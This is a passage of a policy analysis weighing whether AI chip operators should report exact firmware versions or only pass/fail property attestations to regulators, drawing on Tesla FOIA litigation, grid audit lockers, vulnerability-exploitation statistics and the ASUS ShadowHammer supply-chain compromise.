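Tesla has had to request this treatment and justify it. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated 9 March, Tesla asked NHTSA to apply Exemption 4 to material about eight crashes. In a separate letter, it argued that disclosure would help competitors improve their own software, and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. Brand damage is a different harm from the loss of a secret. Disclosing a real fault in a product would also damage a company's brand, and a safety regulator has little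 reason to prevent that.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA to obtain the self-driving crash data. In 2025 Tesla asked the judge to block disclosure, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version worked and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system, as Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reported. A chipmaker could make the same argument about failure rates for each firmware build.

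The court ruled partly for each side on 25 March 2026. According to FOIA Advisor, it allowed Tesla's versions and narratives to stay secret but rejected the redaction of other manufacturers' information. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court found disclosing the versions would cause competitive harm. The court did not uphold the redaction of Tesla's data on approved operating areas, because the parties still disputed whether releasing it would cause harm.

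Several of the court's reasons would help a chipmaker or an operator. Any Tesla driver can see some of the disputed data on the car's touchscreen or in a phone app, and the Post argued that this made the data public. The judge disagreed, because a driver sees individual data points while the regulator holds the aggregate. By the same reasoning, a table of which chips run which build could stay confidential even though NVIDIA publishes every version number in it. The judge also looked at how Tesla itself treats the information, so an operator could keep its versions confidential even if its rivals published theirs. And because NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests, Tesla could reasonably rely on the agency to keep granting them.

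The Department of Justice's summary *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) describes another, earlier suit over Tesla records that supports the same conclusion. The requester lost partly because he could not show that anyone had officially disclosed the specific information he wanted. By that reasoning, a rumour or leak about an operator's firmware would not oblige a regulator to release its own records.

These decisions came from trial judges, and other courts can disagree with them. But the regulator has Tesla's version data and the public still doesn't, which suggests that a regulator can hold such data without exposing it. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether one version crashes more than another. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla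 had redacted the reasons, and a Dutch file on the system was also sealed.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Chipmakers could also point to trade agreements that restrict demands for source code. Under Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), for example, none of the three countries may require a company from another to hand over its software's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software or a product that contains it.

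Version numbers and hashes are not source code, and nobody can recover an algorithm from them, so a country could demand exact reports without breaching the clause. The article also makes an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to make source code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Governments that agreed to let regulators read source code on those terms are very unlikely to have thought version numbers too sensitive for a regulator to see.

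Property reports may conflict with these clauses more often than exact reports do, because somebody has to examine each build before certifying it, and a thorough examination may well require the source code. If Canada refused to admit an American chip until a Canadian laboratory had read the firmware's source code, it would make access to the code a condition of import. Canada might reply that the review was an "examination" under the exception, but a standing requirement for every build doesn't look much like a specific case. An American regulator dealing with NVIDIA would not have this problem, because the article protects only companies from the other countries. A chipmaker could also avoid it by voluntarily giving its code to a laboratory of its choice.

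### Identifying an operator by its configuration

Operators have their own reasons to hide exact versions. A data centre's configuration includes the GPU driver, the vBIOS, the CPU firmware and the settings of each. Each may be common while the combination is rare, just as many people share a birthday or a postcode but few share both.

Suppose a regulator publishes exact reports with the operators' names and the chip identifiers removed. Each of 60 operators uses one of five driver versions, one of four vBIOS versions, one of three CPU firmware versions and one of two settings, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 possible combinations. If all combinations are equally likely and the operators choose independently, the chance that none of the other 59 shares a given operator's combination is (119/120)⁵⁹, or about 61%. On average, about 37 of the 60 operators would have a unique combination.

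| Fields in the published record | Possible combinations | Other operators expected to share it | Chance that a given operator is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 11.8 | Almost zero |
| Driver and vBIOS | 20 | 3.0 | 5% |
| Driver, vBIOS and CPU firmware | 60 | 1.0 | 37% |
| All four | 120 | 0.5 | 61% |

In practice, some combinations are more common than others because many operators install whatever the chipmaker recommends. Suppose each operator has an even chance of using the recommended combination and otherwise picks at random from the remaining 119. The chance that a given operator's combination is unique falls to 39%. But an operator that departs from the recommendation has a unique combination 78% of the time, while one that follows it almost never does. Removing names therefore protects operators that follow the recommendation much better than those that depart from it,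 and the latter may have the most to hide.

To identify an operator from a unique combination, a reader has to know from another source who uses it, perhaps a job advertisement, a conference talk or a former employee. Lambert's work on the Tesla reports shows that such matching is practical. The public copies still give the city, the month, the vehicle, the speed before the crash and the time of the incident. Lambert matches redacted reports to crashes covered by local newspapers by converting the time to the local time zone, comparing it with the time police gave, and checking the other details. Tesla had blacked out the software version on those reports, but this didn't affect the matching.

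The regulator does not need to identify operators by their configurations, because it normally knows which operator holds which chips, and both kinds of report identify the chip. The risk of such identification is therefore a reason not to publish exact reports, or share them widely with the names removed, but only a weak reason not to send them to the regulator in confidence. The regulator can also reduce the risk by collecting less. If it needs only the driver version, an operator in the example has the same record as about a dozen others.

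Upgrade plans are different because they reveal more when the operator is named. If an operator tries a new driver on 40 chips in March and switches on confidential computing for 2,000 in April, it may be about to offer a service to banks or hospitals, which a competitor would like to know in March. The operator may already be sending much of this information to NVIDIA, which collects versions from customers that use its monitoring service and will issue them a signed inventory report. But an operator does not forfeit a secret by sharing it with a supplier under contract, and it can reasonably trust a supplier with something it would not tell the public.

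Plans also lose their value once the operator carries them out. If competitors were the only concern, the regulator could accept exact reports a month or two late. Late reports would be less useful for noticing problems as they happen, but the regulator could still work out in June which chips ran a flawed build in April.

### Discrimination against rival software

Operators may also fear discrimination, an objection Sadeghi and Stüble raised to exact reports from home computers. In *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, Chen, Löhr and colleagues warn that a verifier can use configuration data to discriminate against software vendors and particular operating systems. A regulator might, for example, favour operators that use a domestic company's software, or find reasons to inspect those that don't.

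Chen and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof that a machine is running one of several acceptable configurations, without disclosing which. They designed it for the security chip in a PC, but with an AI chip in its place it would work roughly as follows:

1. The regulator and the operator agree on a list of acceptable builds, whose hashes are *b*₁ to *b*ₙ.
2. The regulator sends a nonce.
3. The chip, which is running a build with hash *b*, picks a random number *r* and computes *C* = *g*ᵇ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public numbers and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. It signs *C* together with the nonce and gives *r* to the host computer.
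4. The host divides *C* by *g* raised to the power of each hash on the list. For the build that the chip is running, the powers of *g* cancel and leave *h*ʳ. For any other build, a power of *g* remains.
5. The host treats the *n* results as public keys. It knows the secret key *r* for exactly one of them, and it uses *r* to make a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds one of the secret keys in a set without revealing which.
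6. The regulator computes the same *n* public keys from *C* and the list, and checks the ring signature and the chip's signature.

The random number *r* hides the build, because *C* could have come from any hash with a suitable *r*. A host running an unlisted build would know none of the secret keys, so it could not produce the signature. No verifier or proxy needs to see the exact version, and the regulator can choose for itself which builds to accept. The ring signature grows with the list but would take up less than a kilobyte for twenty builds. The main obstacle is that an AI chip would probably need a new command. Chen and colleagues noted that the security chips of their day could do the arithmetic but had no command for creating and signing *C*, and that a firmware change could add one.

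The proof prevents discrimination among the builds on the list, but a biased regulator can refuse to list a rival's software. The regulator could also identify a build by elimination, asking about a list of two builds and then about one of them alone, so the operator has to be able to reject lists that are too short. The proof does not conceal who made the chip, so it would not protect a chipmaker from bias against its hardware. Published criteria and a right of appeal address bias against software more directly, and still let the regulator reject a build for good reasons.

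### Evidence lockers and controlled viewing

A regulator can also inspect records of exact versions without taking them away. North American electricity companies already work under such an arrangement. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security standards for the grid and, with regional bodies, audits companies against them. One standard, CIP-010-4, requires companies to record a baseline configuration for their more important control systems, including the operating system or firmware version, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Auditors have to see the same kind of information that AI operators would like to withhold, and a stolen copy could help someone attack the grid.

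NERC protects companies' evidence with a Secure Evidence Locker, an isolated system that encrypts each upload on arrival and keeps it apart from other companies' evidence. Auditors read the evidence there and do not take copies, and NERC destroys it when it is no longer needed. A company that doesn't want to upload anything can build its own locker, if the locker meets NERC's requirements.

An AI chip scheme could copy this design and improve on it, because the chips sign their reports. The operator would send property reports to the regulator every day and put the exact reports in a locker. It would also send the regulator a digest of each day's exact reports, with a secret random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. If an inspector later opened the locker, the chips' signatures would show that the operator had not altered a version, and the digest would show that it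 had not removed or replaced a report.

Such a locker would prevent most of the leaks to rivals and the public that chipmakers and operators fear. Apart from the inspectors' notes, the regulator would hold no records of special builds or upgrade plans that it could publish or release under FOIA. An inspector could compare failure rates by build inside the locker and take away only the conclusion. Some information would still get out, because an inspector who learns that a customer has a special build will remember it and may work for a competitor two years later. Confidentiality agreements and limits on later employment would help reduce this risk.

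Separate lockers slow some of the regulator's work. Inspectors would have to visit or query 60 lockers to find every chip in the country that runs build Y. One shared locker would make the search easy but would also be a much better target for thieves.

Neither kind of locker prevents discrimination, because an inspector who wants to favour one vendor only needs to see the information. Controlled viewing therefore doesn't help a chipmaker that distrusts the regulator itself, perhaps because the regulator serves a rival state or owns a competitor. In that case, the cryptographic proof has a real advantage over a locker, and the claim that no lesser protection will do is plausible. A chipmaker or operator that fears its competitors has a much weaker case for withholding the version from the regulator altogether, since a locker, or even an ordinary duty of confidentiality, would address most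 of those fears.

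## Keeping unpatched vulnerabilities from attackers

A duty of confidentiality restrains officials and deters competitors, but it does nothing to stop a thief. The security argument for property reports is therefore harder to answer than the trade-secret one. It has three premises:

1. To break into an AI chip through a known flaw, an attacker has to find a chip that lacks the fix.
2. A regulator that collects exact reports holds a list of such chips, and an attacker might obtain it.
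3. A regulator that collects property reports holds no such list.

### What an attacker can already find out

NVIDIA's security bulletins list the affected driver versions for each flaw and the first version that contains the fix. They have to be this specific because operators use them to decide what to update. Anyone who knows which version a chip runs can look up its known flaws in a few minutes. Exact reports would reveal which version each chip runs, information that isn't in the bulletins.

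For many other products, attackers can supply the link themselves, because the machines are visible from the internet. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of the year, using data from VulnCheck, a firm that tracks such flaws. A third were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and attackers kept targeting equipment at the edge of company networks. VulnCheck could find machines on the public internet that still had some of the flaws, and an attacker who can do the same would gain little from a regulator's list.

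Outsiders can't easily read a GPU's firmware version, because the GPU normally sits behind a host computer and doesn't respond to outside requests. But anyone who rents a confidential-computing machine can request an attestation that lists the driver and vBIOS versions. The attestation covers only the rented chips, but if an operator keeps its whole fleet on one version, a single rental may reveal the version on thousands of chips.

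An intruder who is already inside an operator's network may also find the operator's own inventory, and many intruders get in without exploiting a flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the first way in for 32% of the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. This was more than any other method, followed by fraudulent phone calls at 11% and an earlier compromise at 10%. The first premise therefore holds only for some attackers. A regulator's list would be most useful to an outsider who wants to choose among many operators' chips without renting from each of them.

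### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Hiding patch levels can help only between the release of a fix and its installation. Before the fix exists, no chip has it.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day they were published in the CVE system, the standard catalogue of software flaws. The share was about 29% in 2025, when VulnCheck counted 884 such flaws, and 23.6% in 2024, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came an average of a week before the patch. In 2018, it came 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers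 exploited secretly for months can greatly lower the mean, so the negative figure doesn't show that attackers usually exploit flaws before the patch.

Property reports have their clearest security advantage when an attacker privately discovers a flaw that exists only in certain builds. If the flaw is in build Y, a stolen file of exact reports would show which chips run Y, while a stolen file of property reports would show only that all the chips passed, because the certifier doesn't yet know about the flaw.

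Operators have less and less time to patch flaws that attackers exploit after publication. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and found that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The two medians cover different sets of flaws. CISA's catalogue is more selective, and included only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy machines. VulnCheck's longer list also includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit.

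As far as anyone can tell, attackers never exploit most flaws. Garrity counted only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. Roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. These figures cover software of all kinds, most of it easier to reach than a GPU's firmware, so they are only a rough guide to the risk for AI chips. They still suggest that an operator runs a real risk if it takes two months to install a fix for a serious flaw, whether or not anyone can see its version numbers.

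### Attacking with and without a list

The value of a list depends on what happens to an attacker who has to guess. Suppose that 5% of chips are vulnerable, that the attacker picks targets at random, and that operators notice 10% of failed attempts. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An attempt can succeed, fail and be noticed, or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries another chip. If *v* is the share of chips that are vulnerable and *d* is the chance that someone notices a failure, the attacker's chance of succeeding before detection is

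*v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) × *d*).

With *v* at 5% and *d* at 10%, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. If operators notice only 1% of failures, it rises to about 84%. An attacker with an accurate list succeeds on the first attempt in either case.

| Share of chips vulnerable | No list, 10% of failures noticed | No list, 1% of failures noticed | Accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
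| 5% | 34% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that an attack always works on a vulnerable chip and that an operator that notices an attempt can permanently block the attacker. Real attackers may come back, which makes concealment less useful than the table suggests.

Concealment helps most where operators notice failed attempts and few chips are vulnerable. It does little for an operator with poor monitoring, because an attacker can keep guessing. Kutscher reports that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in cases of espionage or of North Koreans working under cover as IT staff. If victims take that long to notice a successful intrusion, they probably miss most failed attempts too, so the 1% column is more realistic for an ordinary company. A well-guarded data centre may do much better. An attacker who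 can't risk being noticed would gain the most from a list, since a single blind attempt succeeds only 5% of the time.

An old list of vulnerable chips is still useful to an attacker. If half the chips on it have since received the fix, an attacker who works through it still succeeds 91% of the time when operators notice 10% of failures. If only a fifth remain vulnerable, the attacker succeeds 71% of the time, about twice the 34% for an attacker who guesses. Delaying exact reports by a month or two would protect an operator's upgrade plans from competitors, but it would protect much less against attackers.

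The harm also depends on how likely the list is to leak. If an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining the regulator's list, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 34% to 38% with good monitoring and by less than one percentage point with poor monitoring. These small increases are a drawback of exact reports.

### When a failed property marks the chip

The third premise, that property reports leave nothing for a thief to find, depends on the property. If the property is "fully patched", a chip that fails has a known flaw, so the regulator's list of failures is a list of targets. In the example above, the attacker is looking for the 5% of chips that fail. An attacker who only wants to separate vulnerable chips from the rest would treat every failing chip alike. For that decision, the property report passes the same-action test and is as good as an exact report, and slightly more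 convenient because the attacker doesn't have to look up which firmware versions are vulnerable.

A failure reveals less when the chip could be missing any of several fixes. An attacker who can exploit only one flaw needs chips that lack the fix for that flaw, and a chip that is "not fully patched" may lack a different one. Testing a separate property for each flaw would remove this protection, and a regulator that wanted to follow up on a particular bulletin would probably ask for such a test.

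The sample result from Kostal and colleagues also shows that the machine is missing patches, without giving a version number. It rates the processor "OutOfDate", names two advisories, and dates the platform's patch level to 14 May 2025, although the result was valid from 2 December of that year. A thief could read the advisories to learn the machine's vulnerabilities and use the date to look for later advisories. The result can't be used as proof after eight hours, but the machine stays out of date until someone updates it.

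Some properties can be reported without revealing which chips are unpatched. For example, a chip can run only signed code, with debugging disabled, whether or not it has last month's fix. Neither an attacker nor the regulator can tell from a pass or failure on this property whether the chip is patched. Any report that lets the regulator identify unpatched chips, whatever its format, also lets a thief with the regulator's files identify them.

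### Grace periods

A certifier can reduce the problem with a grace period, a fixed time after a fix is released during which a chip without it still passes. Operators need a grace period anyway, because they have to test an update before installing it on thousands of machines.

Suppose NVIDIA releases a fix for all 10,000 chips in a fleet, and 5,000 still lack it on day 10 and 500 on day 30. Without a grace period, 5,000 chips would be listed as failures in the regulator's file on day 10. With a 30-day grace period, all 10,000 would pass on day 10, and the 500 unpatched chips would fail on day 31.

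The table above shows that the concealment comes at the wrong time. On day 10, half the chips are vulnerable, so hiding the list lowers an attacker's chance of success by only 9 percentage points, to 91%. By day 31, only 5% are vulnerable and hiding the list would lower the attacker's chance by 66 points, but the failures start to appear then. A longer grace period would only postpone the problem, because the list becomes more valuable to an attacker as the number of stragglers falls. In practice, early concealment may help somewhat more than the table suggests, since attackers also need time to work out how to use a flaw.

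During the grace period, the regulator can't distinguish an operator that has installed the fix from one that hasn't started, or notice that an update has failed on a group of machines. "Fully patched" now means "has every fix more than 30 days old", which may be good enough for a minor flaw but far too lenient for one that attackers are already using. A certifier could set a shorter period for dangerous flaws, but this would also reveal sooner which operators haven't installed the fix.

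A regulator that accepts such a property needs at least to know the rule behind it. The draft by Kostal and colleagues has an optional field that identifies the policies a verifier applied. For the processor, the draft also records which version of Intel's verification data the verifier used. A verifier with old data would keep checking machines against an old list of fixes, in effect giving operators an unannounced grace period for installing newer ones.

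### Leaks from government databases

The second premise holds only if an attacker has a real chance of obtaining the regulator's file. Governments have lost, or nearly lost, control of comparable records.

CISA used to regulate security at American plants that held dangerous chemicals. Plants sent it surveys of their chemicals, assessments of their security weaknesses, and plans describing their fences, alarms and cyber defences. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, between 23 and 26 January 2024 an intruder attacked the system that held these records through an Ivanti remote-access device. The records were encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or moved beyond the device. It still warned the plants because the intruder might have accessed the records.

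The government gave a less reassuring account in its notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025), a US senator, attached to a letter asking CISA for more answers. CISA had limited visibility inside the "antiquated" system and could not rule out access or theft with high confidence. Copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them. The system also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the plants had submitted for vetting. A second system, the CISA Gateway, was compromised at about the same time.

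On 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's devices, and it reported that it had complied rapidly itself. So even an agency that specialises in computer security can lose control of a sensitive system, and it may never learn whether attackers took the contents. After a similar breach, the operators of AI chips would have to assume that the attackers had taken the data.

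But a plant's security plan may be useful to an attacker for years, while a report of a chip's outdated firmware stops being useful once the operator installs the fix. CISA's system still held records of people vetted as far back as December 2015. A chip regulator could limit what a breach would expose by deleting old reports or leaving them in operators' evidence lockers, though it would then have to rely on the operators' records to trace affected chips after an incident.

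In China, the worry is that the government itself would exploit the flaws reported to it. Since September 2021, companies doing business there have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, which will often be before a fix exists. According to *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry has to share these reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners can access its database. Those partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

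The evidence on access is stronger than the evidence on use. Cary and Del Rosso report that Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause, but they caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence service had held back serious flaws from a separate public database, which it runs itself, so that its hackers could use them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

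Under China's rule, the government collects reports of flaws but not the patch levels of particular machines. An intelligence service that had both would know which flaws to use and which chips have them. A foreign operator could reasonably refuse to give exact firmware versions to a regulator that shares data with such a service, and encryption or careful storage by the regulator wouldn't answer that objection.

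The European Union has a narrower rule. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The first warning is due within 24 hours. Manufacturers send their reports through one system, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

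While lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists objected in an October 2023 open letter that it would give governments a running database of unpatched flaws, which hackers would want to steal and intelligence agencies might misuse. The Act's defenders can answer that it covers only flaws that some attacker already knows about, whereas China's rule covers any flaw a company finds. The final text also lets the national authority that receives a report delay sharing it for security reasons. ENISA must protect what manufacturers submit, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* states. The platform has been in use for less than a month, which is too short to test either side's predictions.

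*Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), predicts that the duty will put more pressure on companies to fix flaws and to disclose them to other governments and to customers. If the lawyers are right, each flaw will stay secret for less time but will be recorded in more databases during that time.

### Pressing operators to install fixes

The main reply to the concealment argument is that a regulator that can't see patch levels can't press operators to improve them, and operators are often slow to patch without pressure. The security company Tenable cites a Verizon report on data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed 38% of known exploited flaws in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025.

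On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued a directive setting deadlines for the American agencies under its authority to fix vulnerabilities. The deadlines depend on whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The news site CyberScoop reports that an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies must let CISA scan their systems, so CISA doesn't have to rely entirely on their word. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is extending the approach to cloud providers, which must adopt its new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026.

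Such pressure can outweigh the risk of a leak. In the earlier example, 5% of chips are vulnerable, operators notice 10% of failed attempts, and a blind attacker succeeds 34% of the time. If a regulator with exact reports gets the vulnerable share down to 3%, a blind attacker's chance falls to 24%. Even with a 5% risk that the file leaks, the overall chance is only 27%, and the leak risk would have to exceed 14% before exact reports made a successful attack more likely. If the regulator's pressure reduced the vulnerable share only to 4.5%, a leak risk of about 4% would be enough. The security case for exact reports therefore depends on the regulator acting on them.

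The regulator may not need to know which chips are unpatched to act. An operator could report that 500 of its 10,000 chips still lack a certain fix, and the regulator could set a deadline, demand an explanation and send an inspector to check the count. The operator would keep the list of unpatched chips, which it needs anyway to install the update. Totals would still reveal which operators are slow to patch. If 20% of one operator's chips are vulnerable while the industry average is 5%, an attacker who picks that operator raises their chance of success from 34% to 71%. Totals therefore leak a substantial amount of information, but less than a list identifying the vulnerable chips would.

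A regulator also needs the power to make operators patch. Cary and Del Rosso opposed a plan to copy part of China's system in the United States by requiring companies that reported flaws to Beijing to report them to CISA too. They argued that the American government would gain nothing from the reports because it has neither the mandate nor the ability to defend private networks, and that a shared database of flaws and intrusions would attract foreign spies. The same reasoning applies to a chip regulator that can only offer advice, but one that can suspend a licence or order an update can act on patch levels, so it has a reason to accept some risk in holding them.

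## Spotting anomalous builds

A chip that lacks last month's fix is still running firmware that its maker published and that a certifier may well have approved. A regulator may also want to find anomalous builds, firmware that shouldn't be on the chip at all:

- An *unknown build* matches no reference value.
- An *unevaluated build* has the chipmaker's genuine signature, but no certifier has examined it.
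- An *out-of-place build* has passed its evaluation, but it is on the wrong chip or is running at the wrong time.

### What each report shows

An exact report gives the most detail about an unknown build. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, the GitHub user lripoll96 (2026) posted the output of a failed attestation from an NVIDIA H100 rented from Google. The driver and vBIOS versions matched their manifests and every signature was valid, but one firmware measurement, number 9, had the wrong value. The output gave both the expected hash and the actual one, whereas a property report would have shown only that the chip failed. Because the version numbers alone would have looked normal, a regulator that wants to catch unknown builds needs the measurements as well.

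Sometimes the verifier has no reference value to compare. A user in the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* pointed out that NVIDIA's service had no manifest for one H200 vBIOS, although it had one for an apparently newer version. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats a failed lookup separately from a mismatch, and suggests that a lookup may fail because the version does not support confidential computing. A result of only "fail" would not show whether the reference value was missing or the measurement did not match it.

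An unevaluated build passes if the property being checked is "signed by the maker" but fails if it is "on the certified list". For example, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a check that a GPU driver is one NVIDIA officially released, which a driver can pass without any certifier having examined it. An exact report gives the version, which the regulator has to compare with a list of evaluated builds.

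Either wording makes an out-of-place build harder to catch. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give different minimum vBIOS versions for different models of Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100. The minimum is 96.00.D9.00 for the H100 and H200, 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20 and 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800, so a vBIOS that is right for an H800 would be suspicious on an H100. NVIDIA also does not support downgrading its Hopper firmware package from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. If a chip ran 1.8.0 in March and 1.7.1 in April, a regulator should ask why, but the chip would pass in both months if both versions were on the certified list.

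| Anomaly | Exact report | "Signed by the maker" | "On the certified list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown build | Shows which measurement has no match | Usually fails | Fails |
| Unevaluated build | Shows a version missing from the list of evaluated builds | Passes | Fails |
| Out-of-place build | Shows the version, to compare with the chip's model and history | Passes | Passes, unless the list is specific to models and dates |

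The first result under "signed by the maker" is "usually" rather than always a failure because the maker may have signed a build without publishing its manifest. The chip's signature check would accept that build, but a verifier looking for a manifest would not.

A property report can also give a reason for a failure without naming the build. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, an IETF draft (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), proposes standard codes for this. Under "executables", code 2 means that the machine loaded only recognised, genuine and approved software. Code 32 means that the software is genuine but the verifier can't vouch for some of it because of known flaws, and code 33 means that some of it is unrecognised. A regulator could use these codes to tell an unknown build from one with a known bug. The draft has no standard code for genuine software that nobody has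 evaluated, or for an approved build on the wrong chip. A verifier would have to use the generic warning, code 95, or one of the negative numbers reserved for non-standard reasons.

Both kinds of report fail if someone steals the chip's signing key, because the thief can then sign a false statement about any build.

### The ASUS compromise

In 2018, attackers altered ASUS Live Update, a program on most ASUS computers that updates their drivers and start-up firmware. ASUS's own servers distributed the altered program, which had a valid ASUS signature. The security company Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019 and reported in *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) that it had run from June to November 2018. More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed the altered program, and Kaspersky estimated that the total might exceed a million. *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from CERT-EU, the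 computer emergency team for EU institutions, puts the total at roughly 500,000.

The attackers targeted very few of these machines. The altered program compared a hardware address on each computer with a built-in list, and fetched further malicious software only if it found a match. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples. The number of targets is uncertain because other samples may have contained other addresses. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* later explained that at least one address also belonged to a virtual network adapter and was the same for everyone who used it.

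A property report that guaranteed only "signed by the maker" would have passed every affected computer. A report that guaranteed "on the certified list" would have done better only if the certifier had examined each build itself instead of approving whatever ASUS signed. In the later compromise of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, the altered updates also had valid signatures, so a signature check would have passed them too.

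The case is weaker evidence for watching for rare builds than it may seem, because the altered program was on hundreds of thousands of machines and would not have looked rare. Only the software it fetched for the chosen machines was rare, so comparing machines would have helped only if their measurements covered that software. GPU attestation would not have helped, because the program ran on the host computer.

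### Rarity when every signature is valid

An attacker who gains control of a chipmaker's signing process can give any build a valid signature. Making the build common is harder, because the attacker has to install it on many chips, and the owner of each one might discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that each installation independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the build. A build on 12 chips then has a 98.8% chance of staying hidden, but a build on 1,000 chips has only a 37% chance. An attacker with a few targets therefore has a good reason to keep the build rare, but a regulator that counts how many chips run each build may notice that it is rare.

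The ASUS case suggests that the real chance of exposure can be far lower. If it were one in a million per machine, a build on 500,000 machines would still have a 61% chance of going unnoticed. An attacker might accept the risk of installing the build that widely, so the absence of rare builds doesn't prove that a fleet is clean.

Whether a build is rare also depends on which chips the regulator counts. In the four-build fleet described earlier, build Z is on 12 of 10,000 chips. If 40,000 chips at other companies also run it, it is an ordinary build that this operator uses on few chips. If nobody else runs it, those 12 chips deserve a closer look. A single operator can't tell which is true, but a regulator with exact reports from every operator can. Pseudonymous labels would also work if the verifier used the same label for the same build in every fleet.

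NVIDIA can already make some comparisons of this kind. The monitoring service it uses to collect version data covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service includes cryptographic attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not for the older Hopper generation. The Hopper counts therefore come from software on the host computer, and an intruder who controlled the host could falsify them.

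Most rare builds have legitimate explanations. Every build is rare on the day of its release and again once most chips have moved to newer ones. A build can also be rare because an operator is testing it on a small group of chips, or because it runs on a chip model that sold in small numbers. Rarity can be a reason for a regulator to ask about a build, but it is poor grounds for suspending a licence.

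### Legitimate repairs that look like tampering

Even a mismatch with the reference values, which seems much stronger evidence than rarity, often has an innocent cause. NVIDIA describes one in an advisory about memory repairs on certain Hopper GPUs. If a memory channel is faulty, a diagnostic procedure can permanently disable it by setting fuses on the chip, so the owner doesn't have to return the GPU. The repair also changes the chip's measurements. A repaired chip then fails attestation with drivers before r550.127.05, which don't accept the new measurements.

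The advisory lists five affected driver versions, including 550.90.07, the version in NVIDIA's sample claims. NVIDIA says these failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver. Until they upgrade, operators can show their security teams the advisory to confirm that a failure comes from a known hardware change, not a break-in.

This explanation could also help an attacker. A security team used to seeing old drivers fail on repaired chips may assume the same cause when a chip has actually been altered. Before accepting the explanation, a regulator would want evidence that someone had repaired the chip and that the failure disappeared after the driver update.

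The mismatch that lripoll96 reported probably had an innocent cause too. It appeared after the rented machine rebooted in February and again in March 2026, with the same wrong hash both times. Further reboots didn't clear it, but fully stopping and starting the machine did. Google Cloud lists the mismatch at measurement 9 as a known issue, recommends the same remedy, and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

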